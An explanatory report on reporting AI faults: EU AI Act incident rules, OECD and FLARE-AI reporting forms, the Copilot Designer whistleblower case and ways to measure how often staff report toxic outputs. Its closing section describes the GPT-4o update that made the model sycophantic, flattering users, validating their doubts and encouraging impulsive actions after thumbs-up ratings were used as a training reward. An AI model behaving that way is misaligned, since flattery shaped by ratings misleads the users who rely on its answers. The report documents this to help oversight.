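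The provider then has to report the serious incident to the authorities, generally within 15 days of becoming aware of it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. The limit is ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an incident that harms people's collective interests across several EU countries. If the deployer can't reach the provider, the provider's duties pass to the deployer. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a provider counts as unreachable if it doesn't answer within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields.

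Unlike the duty to support AI literacy, these duties don't apply yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Some copies of Article 73 still give August 2026 as the start date. The July 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which are in another chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 has little practical effect without those rules.

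Even in a high-risk system, most offensive outputs would not be serious incidents. The definition, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A slur alone would probably not qualify as such a breach, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits reporting to breaches that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Commission's examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. Psychological harm can count as serious harm to health only if it amounts to a disease that stops a person from carrying on significant activities.

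A wrong answer is more likely to qualify. In one of the Commission's examples of an incident that indirectly causes harm, an incorrect analysis of a medical image leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis, which injures the patient.

The Commission defends its narrow reading by saying that authorities would otherwise receive reports that need no action from them. That is sensible for a regulator with limited staff. But authorities may then never hear about a fault that produces one slur in each of 500 organisations, and only the provider could notice the pattern.

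### Shared databases and forms

Organisations can also report voluntarily to databases that collect incidents from many sources. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out a common format for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The format has 29 items, seven of them mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. Countries don't have to adopt the format.

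The format serves policymakers better than developers. It makes the system's name and version and the steps to reproduce the fault optional, although a developer can do little without them. It also puts "overreliance and intentional misuse" in one category, which would group a nurse who trusted a wrong answer with somebody who set out to cause harm.

The OECD also runs an online incident monitor. When Perset and colleagues wrote, it found incidents by scanning news reports, although the OECD planned to accept submissions from the public. The monitor's entry on the law firm's faulty filing, *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes for AI-Generated Errors in Court Filing*, includes an AI-generated summary and explanation. A monitor based on news can show which incidents attract attention, but it will miss a slur that one caseworker saw and deleted.

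Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that they differ in almost every respect. The table shows four of them, along with FLARE-AI, the form the researchers built.

| Form | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's content report | Safety incidents in OpenAI's systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| Anthropic's form on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in Anthropic's systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
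| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents in any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Incidents, hazards and vulnerabilities in any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

A vulnerability is a weakness, usually in security, that could lead to an incident, so a vulnerability form may be the wrong place to report a slur that appeared after a harmless request. Google, for example, uses a separate channel for reports about offensive content. Employees can't be expected to know this, so it helps to have one internal contact who does.

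FLARE-AI builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and other researchers for standard flaw reports. The user first answers whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine which questions come next. The user can download the finished report or send it to several developers and databases at once.

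Reporting through FLARE-AI would help when a fault affects several companies' models, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their competitors. It doesn't replace a legal report, because FLARE-AI doesn't format reports for regulators.

### Do providers act on reports?

Some complaints lead to quick action. X deleted some of Grok's posts within hours, and xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify the problem quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). But those posts were public and had caused an outcry, and xAI could fix at least part of the problem by removing an instruction. A private report about a rarer fault has no public pressure behind it and no such simple fix.

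Copilot Designer, a Microsoft tool, made images using OpenAI's model DALL-E 3. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, reports that Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, found that the harmless prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a sexualised image of a woman. Other images showed violence or underage drinking.

Microsoft first told Jones to take the findings to OpenAI, and he did. In December 2023 he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, and by his account Microsoft's lawyers demanded that he delete it. After three months of trying to get the problems fixed, he wrote to Microsoft's board and the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2024. Microsoft replied that it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him.

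Jones thought the main problem was in OpenAI's model, but said ChatGPT users didn't get the same harmful images because OpenAI had added safeguards that Microsoft's product lacked. If so, Microsoft could have reduced the harm without waiting for OpenAI to change the model. An organisation that buys a product built on another company's model could also find it unclear which company should fix a fault. It should report the fault to the company that sold it the product and ask who will fix it.

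The case is old, concerns images and rests largely on Jones's account. But it shows that a persistent expert inside the company could spend months on a complaint without getting a result that satisfied him, and an office worker who clicks a report button once has much less influence.

These cases can't show how often reports succeed. Microsoft says it reviews all customer feedback but doesn't say how much of it leads to a change. Longpre and colleagues examined forms and consulted 49 experts, so they can describe what discourages people from reporting but not how many people report. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know the reporting channels existed, or which one to use. Others were unsure whether they could stay anonymous or publish what they had found. Ordinary employees probably know even less about the channels.

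Longpre and colleagues conclude that "flaw reporting for AI is not working at present". They are promoting their own reporting tool, FLARE-AI, but the obstacles they describe are real. They have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI increases the number of reports or speeds up the response, and leave this to future research. They also did not test whether reports make models less toxic.

An organisation can estimate what share of toxic outputs its staff report. Suppose software searches three months of logged outputs for abusive language, people confirm that 40 of the flagged outputs are toxic, and staff had reported six of them. The reporting rate is 15%. If staff report 12 of 30 toxic outputs in the next three months, the rate rises to 40%. Reports have doubled while toxic outputs have fallen by a quarter, so a manager who saw only the reports would think the tool was getting worse.

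The software will miss some toxic outputs, so the true reporting rate may be lower. Searching the logs also means reading what employees have typed, so the organisation should tell employees in advance and remove their names from the logs.

To find out whether its reports lead to fixes, the organisation would need to compare faults it has reported with similar faults it has not. It could report a random half of the minor faults from its search straight away, then retest all of them a month later, just before reporting the other half. If more of the reported faults than the unreported ones have disappeared, the reports probably helped. The test would miss the benefit if the reports led the provider to make a general fix that removed faults in both halves. Serious faults should never be included, because the test delays half of the reports.

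### When good ratings hide a problem

Providers also learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can mislead them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

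The update included several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which made the model more likely to give the kinds of answers users had rated highly. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that ratings can favour agreeable answers. It can't say how much of the problem the ratings caused.

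Ratings then contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the update. The company had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and most of its automated tests of the model's behaviour looked good. Some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release, which it later described as "the wrong call".

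By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had monitored the model for two days, partly through user feedback, and was convinced that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. User feedback helped to reveal the problem, although it had also contributed to it. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

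A thumbs-up shows only that somebody liked an answer, perhaps because it was right, because it was flattering, or because they didn't notice an error in it. A thumbs-down is ambiguous too, since people also use it when a model correctly refuses a request. If someone reports in writing that the assistant copies slurs from incoming emails, the developer knows what to look for and can test the claim, whether or not most users are happy with the tool.

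However, users can report only the faults they can see. A slur is obvious to its reader, but if a model writes slightly colder letters to people with foreign names, the letters may never offend anyone enough to be reported. To find this bias, an organisation would have to request the same letter many times with different names and compare the results.

Employers can make OpenAI's mistake on a smaller scale. Microsoft offers organisations a "satisfaction rate" for Copilot, which is the percentage of ratings from the past 28 days that were thumbs-up. Suppose 1,800 of 2,000 ratings are positive, a rate of 90%. If four more people give a thumbs-down because Copilot has produced a slur, the rate falls to 89.8%. A manager who watches only the dashboard won't notice the problem, so somebody has to read the comments submitted with the ratings.
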